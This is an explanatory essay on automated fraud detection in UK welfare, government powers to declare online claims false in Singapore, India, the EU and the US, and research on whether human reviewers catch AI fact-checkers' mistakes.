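DWP has used a machine-learning model since May 2022 to check requests for Universal Credit advances, loans that cover the wait for a first payment. The model, described in the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), scores each request for the likelihood of fraud or error, and DWP pauses payment if the score is above a threshold. A caseworker then reviews the request and decides whether to pay. The outcome goes back into the model's training data.

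DWP mixes the high-scoring requests with a randomly chosen control group and doesn't tell caseworkers which are which. The control group addresses the first problem in the example of the northern and southern claimants, because the department also learns about requests that the model gave low scores. Keeping the groups hidden from caseworkers prevents a high score from influencing them.

In 2024-25 the model was around three times as effective as random selection at identifying fraud risk. But it referred too many people aged 45 and over and too many non-UK nationals relative to the fraud that caseworkers confirmed in those groups. People it referred were usually delayed by one day and also had to find extra evidence. DWP could test only age among the nine characteristics that equality law protects, because too few claimants had answered its questions about the others.

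The fairness test uses caseworkers' decisions as its ground truth. If caseworkers were quicker to suspect foreigners of fraud, more of the model's referrals of foreigners would appear correct, and the test would understate the bias. An independent check would need a second group of people to judge a sample of the same cases, preferably without seeing anyone's nationality.

DWP is now testing AI in a much larger programme, Targeted Case Review, in which agents check existing Universal Credit claims by asking claimants for documents and interviewing them. The Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that a selected claim may involve an overpayment, an underpayment or fraud. In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews, Raising Concerns Over Transparency* reported that the department was testing a model to help choose which claims to review.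 DWP said that staff would still make all the decisions, but researchers warned that the model could disadvantage some claimants.

DWP completed 1.15 million reviews between August 2022 and March 2025, and Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026), in *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, expect millions of claimants to go through one in the coming years. If the department trains its new model on past reviews, whom the model selects will depend heavily on the definition of a successful selection. A model trained to find any incorrect claim would also select people whom DWP had underpaid, while one trained to find large savings would mostly leave them out.

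In October 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation since 2023, how many of those referrals were upheld, and how the results differed between protected groups. The government gave none of these figures, replying that it does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). That is consistent with the advances model, which refers requests to caseworkers, not fraud investigators. But a caseworker can reject a request as fraudulent, so the public still has good reason to want the figures.

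A review can be distressing even if it finds nothing wrong. In Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026), a woman describes how repeated reviews affected her. DWP knew she had a history of suicidal thoughts. An agency misses this kind of harm if it counts only wrongly stopped payments as false positives.

### Data matching in the United States

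US federal agencies are combining more of their records to look for fraud. A March 2025 executive order required them to remove barriers to sharing unclassified data, and the Treasury's Do Not Pay service lets them check people against death records and other lists before paying them. Weidinger wants this kind of data sharing to cover permanent benefit programmes as well as the temporary ones Congress creates during recessions.

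One argument for these programmes is that fraud is becoming more automated. An official in the Social Security Administration's Office of the Inspector General said that criminals are turning to AI to commit fraud while the government turns to it to fight them (Graham, 2026, *AI ‘is changing the game’ in fraud threats and prevention efforts*).

Some matches are much stronger evidence of fraud than others. If 200 applicants with different names use the same bank account, organised fraud is a likely explanation, and many of the named people may be victims of identity theft. A payment to someone listed as dead is more ambiguous, because a relative could be stealing the money or a clerk could have recorded the wrong person's death. A difference between two income records is weaker evidence still, as Robodebt and MiDAS showed. All three may involve improper payments, but only the first is good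 evidence of fraud on its own.

### Do agencies need these systems?

The agencies have a serious argument for using models. Their losses are large, and both organised criminals and individual claimants exploit weak controls. By early 2025, DWP had about 5,700 people, including contractors, working on Targeted Case Reviews, and still couldn't review every claim. It has to choose which claims to review, and the main alternatives to a model are simple rules, tips from the public and random checks.

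An angry neighbour or former partner can send in a tip about someone who has done nothing wrong. DWP's most senior civil servant told MPs in a letter that the department acknowledges a tip but generally can't lawfully tell the sender what came of it (Schofield, 2025, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). People who make mistaken accusations therefore usually don't learn that they were wrong.

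Random checks treat everyone equally, but most of them find nothing. The advances model's threefold improvement is therefore useful, though most of its referrals could still be wrong. If 2% of randomly chosen requests were fraudulent, 6% of the requests referred by a model three times as effective would be fraudulent.

The model's direct savings have also been small. It led caseworkers to reject about 7,000 requests over three years, which saved less than £5 million. Schofield credits DWP's controls as a whole with preventing much more. That may be right, but the department has no formal programme of random checks to measure fraud in advances, and its estimate for 2024-25 ranged from zero to £60 million.

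Targeted Case Review has saved far more, an estimated £581 million by March 2025, at a cost of about £358 million. Its selection method is harder to judge. In 2024-25, 20% of the claims it reviewed were incorrect, compared with 24% in the random sample that DWP uses for its statistics. The National Audit Office cautions that the random sample counts any error above 10p, while the reviews look for larger ones. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the targeting worked. DWP could settle the question by applying the same minimum error to both groups.

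A shortage of investigators is a reason to rank claims for review, but not to skip the investigation. Robodebt and MiDAS used software instead of investigation to decide what a person had earned, and MiDAS also used it to decide what they had intended. Staff at the Dutch tax authority did review the claims its model selected, but they applied the law in a way that turned minor mistakes into ruinous debts. Better targeting would not have made any of these three systems fair. Amsterdam tested the agencies' argument most directly, and its model was no better than the caseworkers.

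Agencies could also use the same data to find people they owe money. DWP underpaid claimants by an estimated £1.2 billion in 2025-26 through official error, and claimants missed out on another £3.7 billion because of their own mistakes. But the department judges Targeted Case Review mainly by how much it saves, and every underpayment a reviewer corrects costs the department money.

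## May a government decide what is false?

Governments have tried very different answers to this question. The main difference is who holds the power to call a claim false.

| | Who decides | What follows | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A minister, then the courts on appeal | An order to publish a correction, among other measures | In force |
| India | A government unit, for claims about the central government | Platforms had to remove or label the post | The Bombay High Court struck down the rule in 2024, and the government appealed |
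| European Union | Platforms, except where national law makes false news a crime | Fines for platforms that handle risks badly | In force |
| United States | No federal body | Officials may contradict a post but not threaten the platform | Lawsuits over federal action against a ratings company |

### Singapore: ministers first, courts later

Singapore's *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act 2019* (Singapore Statutes Online) lets a minister instruct a public body to order someone who has posted a false statement of fact to publish a correction, if the minister thinks this is in the public interest. The public body must follow the minister's instructions.

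A statement of fact is one that a reasonable person would consider a representation of fact. It is false if it is "false or misleading, whether wholly or in part", on its own or in context. Under this definition, PolitiFact's "half true" claims would count as false, and so would many of its "mostly true" ones. The Harlow Bay water post was right about three of forty older houses but misleading about the town as a whole, so a minister could order a correction. The poster's intent doesn't matter. In *The Definition of ‘False Statement of Fact’*, Ihara (2023) examines complaints that the definition is ambiguous and the replies to them.

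The Act's definition of the public interest includes preventing "a diminution of public confidence" in the government's performance of its duties. Ministers can therefore rule on claims about their own departments.

Anyone who receives an order must first ask the minister to cancel it, and can then appeal to the High Court. UKSLSS lists three grounds for setting an order aside: the person did not communicate the statement in Singapore, the statement was true or not a statement of fact, or compliance is technically impossible. The person cannot argue on any of these grounds that a correction was not in the public interest. The court assesses afresh whether the statement is false, according to I-CONnect, a constitutional law blog. A further appeal needs the court's permission.

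In 2020 two Singapore High Court judges disagreed about who bears the burden of proof when someone challenges a government order. One put the burden on the government, in a case brought by the opposition Singapore Democratic Party (The Global Legal Post, *Singapore judge rules burden of proof lies with government*). The other put it on the person who made the statement, in a case brought by The Online Citizen, a political website (Malay Mail, 2020). The Court of Appeal settled the question in October 2021, ruling in *The Online Citizen Pte Ltd v AG* that the burden falls on the person challenging the order. The burden matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, as it was in 2020 for the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, because the side that bears it is then more likely to lose.

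The same judgment limited ministers' power in another way. Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon wrote that the court has the final say on whether a statement is false, and called it "untenable" to treat a statement as false just because a minister has identified it as such (Mothership, 2021). The court dismissed The Online Citizen's appeal but set aside half of one order against the Singapore Democratic Party. That half concerned the statement "Local PMET employment has gone down" (PMET means professionals, managers, executives and technicians). The ministry had issued the order on 14 December 2019, according to Eugene Thuraisingam LLP's *Court of Appeal’s Judgment on POFMA*, so the party waited almost 22 months for the result.

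Software could attach a minister's correction to every copy of a post within minutes, and any mistake in the order would spread just as fast. Software that looks for paraphrases of the claim is more dangerous, because it would decide which posts make the claim without the minister having considered that question. The people who wrote those posts may have no order of their own to appeal against.

### India: the government as judge of claims about itself

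India amended its information technology rules in 2023 to let a central government unit identify "fake, false or misleading" online content about the government's own business. Platforms would then have had to remove the post or attach a disclaimer, according to Editorji's *Supreme Court puts Centre's Fact Check Unit on hold*. The comedian Kunal Kamra, the Editors Guild of India and others challenged the amendment.

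In January 2024 two judges of the Bombay High Court split on the rules. Justice Gautam Patel considered them a form of censorship, while Justice Neela Gokhale upheld them. The government set up the unit that March anyway, and the Supreme Court suspended it the next day. In September a third judge, Justice Chandurkar, cast the deciding vote, siding with Patel. On 26 September the High Court formally declared the rule unconstitutional (Outlook Business, *Bombay HC Calls IT Rules Amendment on Fake News Unconstitutional*).

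Lagatar24 reported that Chandurkar found the phrase "fake, false, and misleading" vague because the rules did not clearly define it. Singapore's definition is broad, but someone who receives an order can at least dispute whether it applies. The challengers also objected that the amendment made the government the ultimate arbiter of truth online (Organiser, *Bombay HC strikes down Union govt's fact-checking unit*, 2024). According to KNA LLP's *November 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the court found that the amendment violated several constitutional rights, including equality before the law and freedom of speech.

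The government appealed. On 10 March 2026 the Supreme Court refused to suspend the High Court's ruling but agreed to hear the case as early as possible, Informist Media reported. Chief Justice Surya Kant said that false news can damage institutions and that "clear demarcated guidelines are needed" (The Bridge Chronicle, *SC Issues Notice to Kunal Kamra, Editors Guild*), so he might prefer a narrower rule to none.

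The government's fact-check unit still publishes rebuttals. A Delhi High Court (2026) order mentions one, dated 10 June 2026, of claims about a minister's visit. Such a rebuttal adds the government's view to the debate, whereas the 2023 rule would have obliged platforms to act on that view.

Large platforms would probably have trained software on the unit's flags. Those flags would have had the same weakness as welfare agencies' records of past investigations, because both depend on where officials look. Ministries complain mostly about false posts that criticise them. If the unit flagged 200 of every 1,000 false posts that criticised the government but only 10 of every 1,000 that flattered it, the software would learn to treat false criticism as 20 times as suspicious as false praise, even if every flag was correct. It would probably flag some accurate criticism too, because accurate and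 false complaints about the same ministry use many of the same words.

### The European Union: regulating risk without a definition

The European Commission describes the Digital Services Act (DSA) as its main legal instrument against disinformation. But Ó Fathaigh, Buijs and van Hoboken (2025) point out in *The Regulation of Disinformation Under the Digital Services Act* that none of the Act's articles mentions disinformation. The word appears only in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start.

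False posts can still come under the DSA as illegal content, which means anything that breaks EU law or the law of any member state. Malta makes it a crime to "maliciously spread false news" that is likely to alarm the public, and Cyprus has a similar offence. National authorities, including the police, can order a platform to act against such a post. Anyone can also report it, and a properly submitted report counts as giving the platform knowledge of the post. If the post is illegal and the platform doesn't remove it quickly, it may be liable. The Commission has warned that broad criminal laws on disinformation threaten free expression, but the DSA gives national authorities a way to enforce them.

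Most false posts are legal, and the DSA addresses them through risk management. The largest platforms must assess and reduce "systemic risks", including harm to civic discourse, elections and public security. Under the recitals, they should also consider content that is legal but misleading. Each company decides what to treat as disinformation, and the Commission judges whether the company has handled the risk adequately.

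The DSA also requires platforms to have "due regard" to users' fundamental rights when they enforce their own rules. Ó Fathaigh and colleagues cite a 2005 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, *Salov v. Ukraine*, which held that the right to free expression does not prohibit people from passing on information they strongly suspect is untrue. They suggest that platforms may therefore need clear definitions of disinformation and should label a post rather than remove it if a label is enough.

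The Code of Conduct on Disinformation contains 43 commitments on matters such as advertising revenue, fake accounts, researchers' access to data and wider use of fact-checkers. Its narrow definition of disinformation requires a motive, but its commitments use the word much more broadly, to include misinformation, influence operations and foreign interference, so they also cover honest mistakes.

The Code is voluntary. Companies choose which commitments to accept, may drop those they no longer consider relevant, and can withdraw. X stayed out when the other major platforms made their commitments official in February 2025 (Agence Europe, *Code of Practice on Disinformation becomes an integral part*). Since July 2025 the Code has been part of the DSA's framework, so auditors check the largest platforms against the commitments they have accepted, and full adherence can count towards their legal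 duty to reduce risk. Some platforms cut their commitments before the audits began, according to Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation*.

EU DisinfoLab (2026), a research organisation, argues that the Code has no proper way to hold platforms to their promises and never defines success. Companies report how many posts they labelled or deleted, which doesn't show whether false claims reached fewer people. The audits have the same weakness because the companies supply the benchmarks that auditors use.

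DSA enforcement has so far concentrated on platform design and transparency. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 over misleading verification badges, an inadequate advertising archive and barriers to researchers, and accepted the company's proposed remedies in July 2026 (Boursorama, *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025*, 2026). In a review for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, Sarah K found that the Commission had focused on risk assessments, children's safety and addictive features (*What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, 2026).

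When the European Commission opened its case against Meta in April 2024, it said it suspected failings in Meta's handling of disinformation campaigns. Its preliminary findings, issued on 3 December 2026, concern scam advertisements (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The advertisements show AI-generated public figures who claim to have made money from an investment. The Commission criticises the systems Meta uses to assess and reduce the risk, and doesn't rule on disputed political or medical claims. Meta can still reply, and a final decision against it could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

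This approach avoids an official list of falsehoods, but it can still change what software flags by changing how much each kind of error hurts the company. If missing a falsehood was once as bad for the company as a wrong flag, and the fear of liability or a fine makes it four times as bad, the company's best threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and a post with a score of 0.3 now gets a flag. The duty to respect free expression pushes the other way by making wrong flags worse for the company, so the outcome depends on which duty the company expects regulators to enforce. Differences between national laws complicate this further, because applying the strictest country's rule everywhere is simpler than building a separate system for each country.

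### The United States: who is censoring whom?

US constitutional law has no general exception to free speech for false statements, so the government can't simply ban misinformation. The dispute is about whether officials may pressure companies to ban it instead.

In *Murthy v. Missouri*, two states and several individuals alleged that the Biden administration had coerced platforms into suppressing posts about COVID-19, the 2020 election and Hunter Biden's laptop. Lower courts ordered officials to stop. In June 2024 the Supreme Court reversed that order by six votes to three, because the plaintiffs had not shown that officials' actions caused their harm or were likely to harm them again. The Court did not decide whether officials had acted unconstitutionally.

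On his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14149, which asserted that the previous administration had "trampled free speech rights" under the guise of combating misinformation and ordered the attorney general to investigate. In March 2026, the parties to the Murthy case signed a *Consent Decree* in the US District Court for the Western District of Louisiana to settle it. For ten years, the Surgeon General, the CDC and the federal cybersecurity agency may not threaten to punish five named platforms to get the plaintiffs' lawful posts removed or demoted. They also may not direct or veto the platforms' decisions about those posts. Officials can still say publicly that a post is wrong, or give a platform information that it is free to ignore.

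Missouri's attorney general presented the decree as protection against the "Biden Administration's censorship regime" (Missouri Attorney General's Office, *Missouri Leads In First Amendment Victory*). DiResta (2026), in *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don’t—Establish*, replies that no court found that such a regime existed, and that after the election both sides of the lawsuit wanted the same account on record. The decree supports DiResta on the legal point, since it states that the settlement is neither evidence of the allegations nor an admission of them.

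A second settlement, with the conservative outlet The Daily Wire and others, goes further by barring the State Department until January 2036 from funding, promoting or using tools intended to suppress or "fact-check" Americans' protected speech. The department can still work on foreign threats.

The free-speech argument behind these measures is serious. A government that regulates and sues technology companies may not need a formal order to influence them, because a company can guess what a displeased official might do next. The decree quotes the Supreme Court's 1943 judgment that no official "can prescribe what shall be orthodox in politics". Officials can also be wrong, or sure too early, and their mistakes are harder to correct if they can discourage discussion of those mistakes.

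Fact-checkers answer that the government is now pressuring them. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the State Department had told consular staff to check whether applicants for skilled-worker visas had worked in fact-checking, content moderation or online safety, and to treat those involved in censoring Americans as ineligible. Later that month the department imposed visa restrictions on five Europeans, including the heads of the Center for Countering Digital Hate and the Global Disinformation Index.

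The best-documented dispute involves NewsGuard, which ran some of the chatbot and election tests described earlier. Advertising agencies use its ratings of news sites to decide where to place ads. Before Andrew Ferguson became chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, he accused NewsGuard of leading "collusive ad-boycotts" against conservative media. In May 2025, under Ferguson, the FTC demanded extensive records about the company's work, according to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages and sued in February 2026.

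The FTC dropped its demand in April, saying that a settlement with three advertising groups, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, had made the records unnecessary. The settlement bars the groups from directing advertisers' money according to views about "the veracity of news reporting" or journalistic standards unless an advertiser explicitly asks. An earlier merger agreement imposed essentially the same conditions on a fourth group, Omnicom.

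The FTC denies that its demand was retaliation. A judge refused NewsGuard a preliminary injunction because it had not shown irreparable harm. The ruling left open whether the FTC had violated NewsGuard's rights. NewsGuard appealed, and the appeal judges questioned its lawyer about the harm it had suffered (Law360, *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*). But in August 2025 a judge blocked a comparable FTC investigation of Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog, and called the case "a straightforward First Amendment violation" (Media Matters, 2025). An appeals court kept the block in place in October.

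Collusion between competing advertising groups is a proper concern for the FTC. But the settlement singles out judgements about accuracy and journalistic standards, which NewsGuard sells. This is hard to reconcile with the principle in the Murthy decree that officials may disagree with speech but not threaten economic punishment to suppress it. FIRE (2026), the free-speech group that represents NewsGuard, objects to the government using its power "to censor journalism whose reporting it opposes". That principle would apply equally to a Biden official threatening Facebook and a Trump official punishing a ratings company.

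The settlement's large-scale effects come from a default setting rather than an official definition of what is false. Agencies buy advertising through software that places huge numbers of ads, and under the settlement that software must not use reliability ratings unless the advertiser asks for them. Advertisers who never think about the setting will fund unreliable sites along with reliable ones.

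A government can also influence automated fact-checking without ordering anyone to do anything. The CDC has already rewritten its web page on vaccines and autism, and the Murthy decree does not prevent it from rewriting others. Doing so would change the verdicts of any software that relies on those pages.

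## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Companies and agencies often defend automated checking by pointing out that a person reviews the results. That could mean that a person is present, can tell when a verdict is wrong, or will correct a wrong verdict. Outsiders can usually confirm only that someone is present.

A reviewer checking the flag on the Harlow Bay water post could catch the mistake only if she saw the university's measurements and had time to read them. Even then, she might confirm the flag if her employer discouraged overrides. In Michigan, about 44% of the fraud findings that staff helped make were wrong.

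According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), a person overseeing a system effectively must have the power to change the outcome, know enough about the situation, be able to stay attentive and act, and want to reduce the risk. A law that only requires a human reviewer does not guarantee any of these conditions.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. A reviewer makes a commission error by following a wrong suggestion, such as a flag on an accurate post. In an omission error, the reviewer leaves a false post up because the system didn't flag it.

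The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. A company that lets reviewers confirm a flag with one click but requires a written reason for lifting it should therefore expect reviewers to confirm too many flags.

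Fraud examiners similarly tend to rely too heavily on risk scores and look for familiar patterns of fraud, according to *Bias in the Loop* (Ugale, 2026). Ugale considers this predictable behaviour under pressure and wants agencies to test both the model's accuracy and how examiners use the tool.

### Does a legal duty to include a human help?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policy documents. Twenty of them restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasised officials' discretion to overrule the software, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement.

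Green argues that none of these approaches reliably protects people. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone rubber-stamp them. Officials with real discretion often use it badly. Police in London thought that matches from a face-recognition system were right three times as often as they were, while US judges frequently overrode recommendations, based on risk scores, to release defendants. Policies that require meaningful human involvement don't define it.

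Green also argues that these policies can make things worse by legitimising flawed systems. A human reviewer reassures the public, then takes the blame when the system fails. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a false face-recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the investigators. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green says that if an agency doesn't trust its software without frequent overrides, it should improve the software or stop using it.

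Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed, since people have caught machine errors in some settings. Green cites the example of child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of a risk model's mistakes. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) also worry about an "illusion of human control", where people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. They recommend several layers of oversight. On a social media platform, a reviewer might correct individual flags, a developer might look for patterns across thousands of flags and retrain the system, and a compliance officer might enforce the company's legal duties.

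The two positions are close. Green objects to policies that assume people can oversee a system, and wants evidence that they can before anyone relies on their oversight. Sterz and colleagues propose conditions that an agency could test.

### Do people believe an AI fact-check that is wrong?

An early experiment used ChatGPT 3.5, which is now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 40 political headlines, half of them true, to 2,159 Americans. Participants saw the headlines alone, with ChatGPT's fact-checks, with the option to see those fact-checks, or with fact-checks written by people. Some participants then reported which headlines they believed, and others reported which they would share.

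ChatGPT correctly rated 18 of the 20 false headlines as false. It rated three of the 20 true headlines as true, four as false and 13 as uncertain. The researchers measured discernment, the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false ones. Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 percentage points, while ChatGPT's made no significant difference. When ChatGPT rated a true headline as false, belief in it fell by about 13 points. When it rated a false headline as uncertain, belief rose by 9 points, though there were only two such headlines.

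This doesn't show that people respond worse to AI than to human fact-checkers, because the human fact-checks helped mostly by increasing belief in true headlines, which ChatGPT could rarely confirm.

Newer chatbots can search the web. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information…*, had 705 Americans rate their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, discuss each one with a chatbot, then rate it again. The chatbots used GPT 5.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. The researchers gave some chatbots a left-leaning outlook and news sources and others right-leaning ones, but told all to cite fact-checkers such as Snopes where possible. The chatbots' verdicts were right 80% to 91% of the time, depending on the chatbot and the type of headline.

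The table shows the average change in trust. Participants used both chatbots in study 1 and chose one in study 2.

| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

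When a headline was true, a wrong verdict from the chatbot reduced trust about as much as a right one increased it. Participants could question the chatbot and see its sources, but on average they still followed its mistakes. They were more resistant when it rated a false headline as true. Whether the chatbot shared their politics made little difference.

Chatbots on X can also change beliefs. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, *@Grok Is This True?* found that chatbot fact-checks changed beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks did in other studies. But when participants knew a fact-check came from Grok, Democrats and Republicans responded differently to it, which did not happen with Perplexity.

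These chatbots help on balance because they are usually right. But readers do not reliably catch their errors, so a platform can't count on users as a safeguard.

### Are a person and a machine better together?

Pairing paid reviewers with AI often works less well than expected, even though they have more time than casual readers and a duty to look carefully. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled over 100 experimental studies and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to help when people were better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better.

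In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), the same researchers repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but fell 0.35 standard deviations short of whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. A company can therefore truthfully report that AI helps its reviewers even if the AI would do better without them. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included a test of the AI alone, so the 0.35 figure is less certain. Results were better when people and AI did different parts of a task, though this could reflect other differences between the studies.

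People can't reliably tell good AI advice from bad. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed more than 41,000 human judgements on subjects including skin cancer, deepfake videos and news headlines. People whose first answer was wrong switched to the AI's correct answer only 34% of the time, while people whose first answer was right kept it 80% of the time when the AI was wrong.

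These people were more stubborn than gullible, which seems to contradict automation bias. They were probably stubborn because they already had an opinion to defend, whereas a reviewer who first sees a post with a flag attached may never form their own.

Berger and colleagues propose that a person and an AI judge each case separately, with a second person deciding when they disagree. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving people AI advice, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. It required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. The gain came from accepting more of the AI's right answers. When the AI was wrong and the first person disagreed with it, the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time, so this method caught fewer of the AI's mistakes.

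Another approach is to send people only the cases that are difficult for the AI. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested this on 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models. An AI checker searched the web and rated each sentence 50 times. The most common rating became the verdict, and the share of ratings that matched it became the checker's confidence.

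The AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual human raters. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, a majority vote of the human raters was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Using the human votes for those sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then tried nine ways of helping the raters with the difficult sentences. The best was to show the AI's search results and quotations from its sources, without its reasoning or verdict. This helped raters when the AI's verdict was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict did even better when the AI was right, but worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. With the quotations alone, the whole system was 91.3% accurate. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*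 (2026) cites another experiment in which seeing the model's answers led people to rely on it too much when it was least confident.

These benefits did not last. With practice, the raters' unaided accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the quotations stopped helping. Showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate on the difficult sentences. A company that tests its review screen only once, on new staff, could therefore choose a design that makes experienced reviewers less accurate.

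### Can two AI systems argue it out?

In a debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person decides. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested this method in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, using 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers. Half of their 68 participants held mainstream views about the pandemic and half were sceptical.

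Participants first judged a claim true or false. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, then debated the claim for three rounds while the participant asked questions. In others, a single copy argued for one side, which was correct half the time.

| Participants | After a debate | After a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
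| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

The figures show the share of right answers before and after. Debate helped both groups, although among sceptics its advantage over a single adviser could be due to chance. The single adviser was often persuasive when wrong. Only 49% of participants who started with the right answer kept it when the adviser argued against it.

The comparison favours debate, because a good chatbot is wrong far less than half the time. Jain and colleagues also tested a one-round debate, which did not make their raters more accurate. Debate may therefore be more useful for protecting people from a misleading adviser than for improving on a good one. These claims also had agreed answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether debate helps when people disagree about what should count as misleading.

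### What must an explanation show?

A reviewer who sees only a verdict cannot check the reasoning or evidence behind it. For *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten fact-checking professionals from five continents about what they needed from automated tools. The fact-checkers wanted to see how the system reached a verdict, including what it searched for, which sources it checked and why it chose some of them. They also wanted the specific passage, audio clip or video frame behind the verdict, so they could examine it themselves.

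The fact-checkers also wanted to know what evidence was missing, which they couldn't learn from a confidence score alone. "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" one asked. Another wanted the tool to give the reason for any doubt, for example that a report's author had often had papers retracted.

For the Harlow Bay post, a useful explanation would list the search terms and quote the town-wide average from the water company's report. It would also note that the system had found no measurements from individual houses, so the reviewer could see where the verdict might be wrong.

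Software may not recognise when a claim cannot be verified. *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026) gave people AI tools for checking data-driven articles. Across 79 verdicts, the automatic checker answered "unverifiable" only once, and never for the claim that the researchers had designed to be unverifiable. Of the 22 participants, 13 preferred to make the final decision themselves after letting the AI start.

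Fact-checkers said in the interviews what they need, but that doesn't prove they would catch more mistakes if they had it. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. The DeepMind results suggest this may be because an argument for a verdict can persuade people whether or not the verdict is right, while quotations leave them to reach their own conclusion. The fact-checkers wanted the reasoning as well, so a sensible compromise might be to show it only after the reviewer has made a first judgement.

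### How long would it take?

The detector in the opening section flagged 58,500 of a million posts, and most of those flags were wrong. At three minutes each, reviewing them takes 2,925 hours. If a million posts arrive every day, the platform needs about 366 reviewers working eight-hour shifts without breaks.

Three minutes is realistic for a short factual check. The other rows in the table use the speeds from the experiments.

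| Type of review | Minutes per item | Hours for 58,500 flags |
|---|---|---|
| The example | 3 | 2,925 |
| DeepMind's raters, first round | 2.4 | 2,321 |
| DeepMind's raters, after practice | 4.6 | 4,500 |
| COVID-19 sessions with AI advisers | 11 | 10,725 |

Sending reviewers only the difficult cases saves less time when each case needs several ratings. In the DeepMind study, people handled 15% of the sentences. Reviewing the same share of the flags would take 427 hours with one rating per flag, but the study used majority votes, with about 5.5 ratings per sentence, which would raise the total to about 2,350 hours.

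Reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose they judge 80% of the flagged posts correctly, whether the flag is right or wrong. They remove 39,600 of the 49,500 wrong flags but also 1,800 of the 9,000 right ones. That leaves 7,200 right flags and 9,900 wrong ones, so precision rises from 15% to 42%, but most of the remaining flags are still wrong.

Reviewing flagged posts also does not reveal the 1,000 misleading posts that the detector missed. These are among 941,500 unflagged posts, so a reviewer who spent 50 hours checking a random 1,000 of the unflagged posts would expect to find about one misleading post.

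### What does a reviewer add when the machine is better?

In November 2026 Mike Caulfield, who has spent eight years building automated fact-checkers, left an AI agent running overnight to check 82 photographs from X. In *Manual fact-checking is over*, Caulfield (2026) describes the results as "far beyond what even one person in a thousand could do". One picture supposedly showed Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children buying a video game in 2004. The agent identified Xbox copies of the game on the shelf behind them and found that this edition did not come out until June 2005. It also found an interview suggesting that the two first met around 2009.

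Another picture showed the actor John Cena in a red floral dress. The agent traced it to a 2023 photograph from a film set, in which Cena wore a T-shirt and a checked miniskirt. The agent matched the paper in his hand, a truck's taillight and the pattern on a wall across the two images.

Caulfield says the work still "requires human validation" but saves hours. He expects every fact-checker to be supervising a largely automated process by mid-2027. He chose and judged the examples himself, and gives no error rate. The examples are still impressive, and few human fact-checkers would have thought to look up the Xbox release date.

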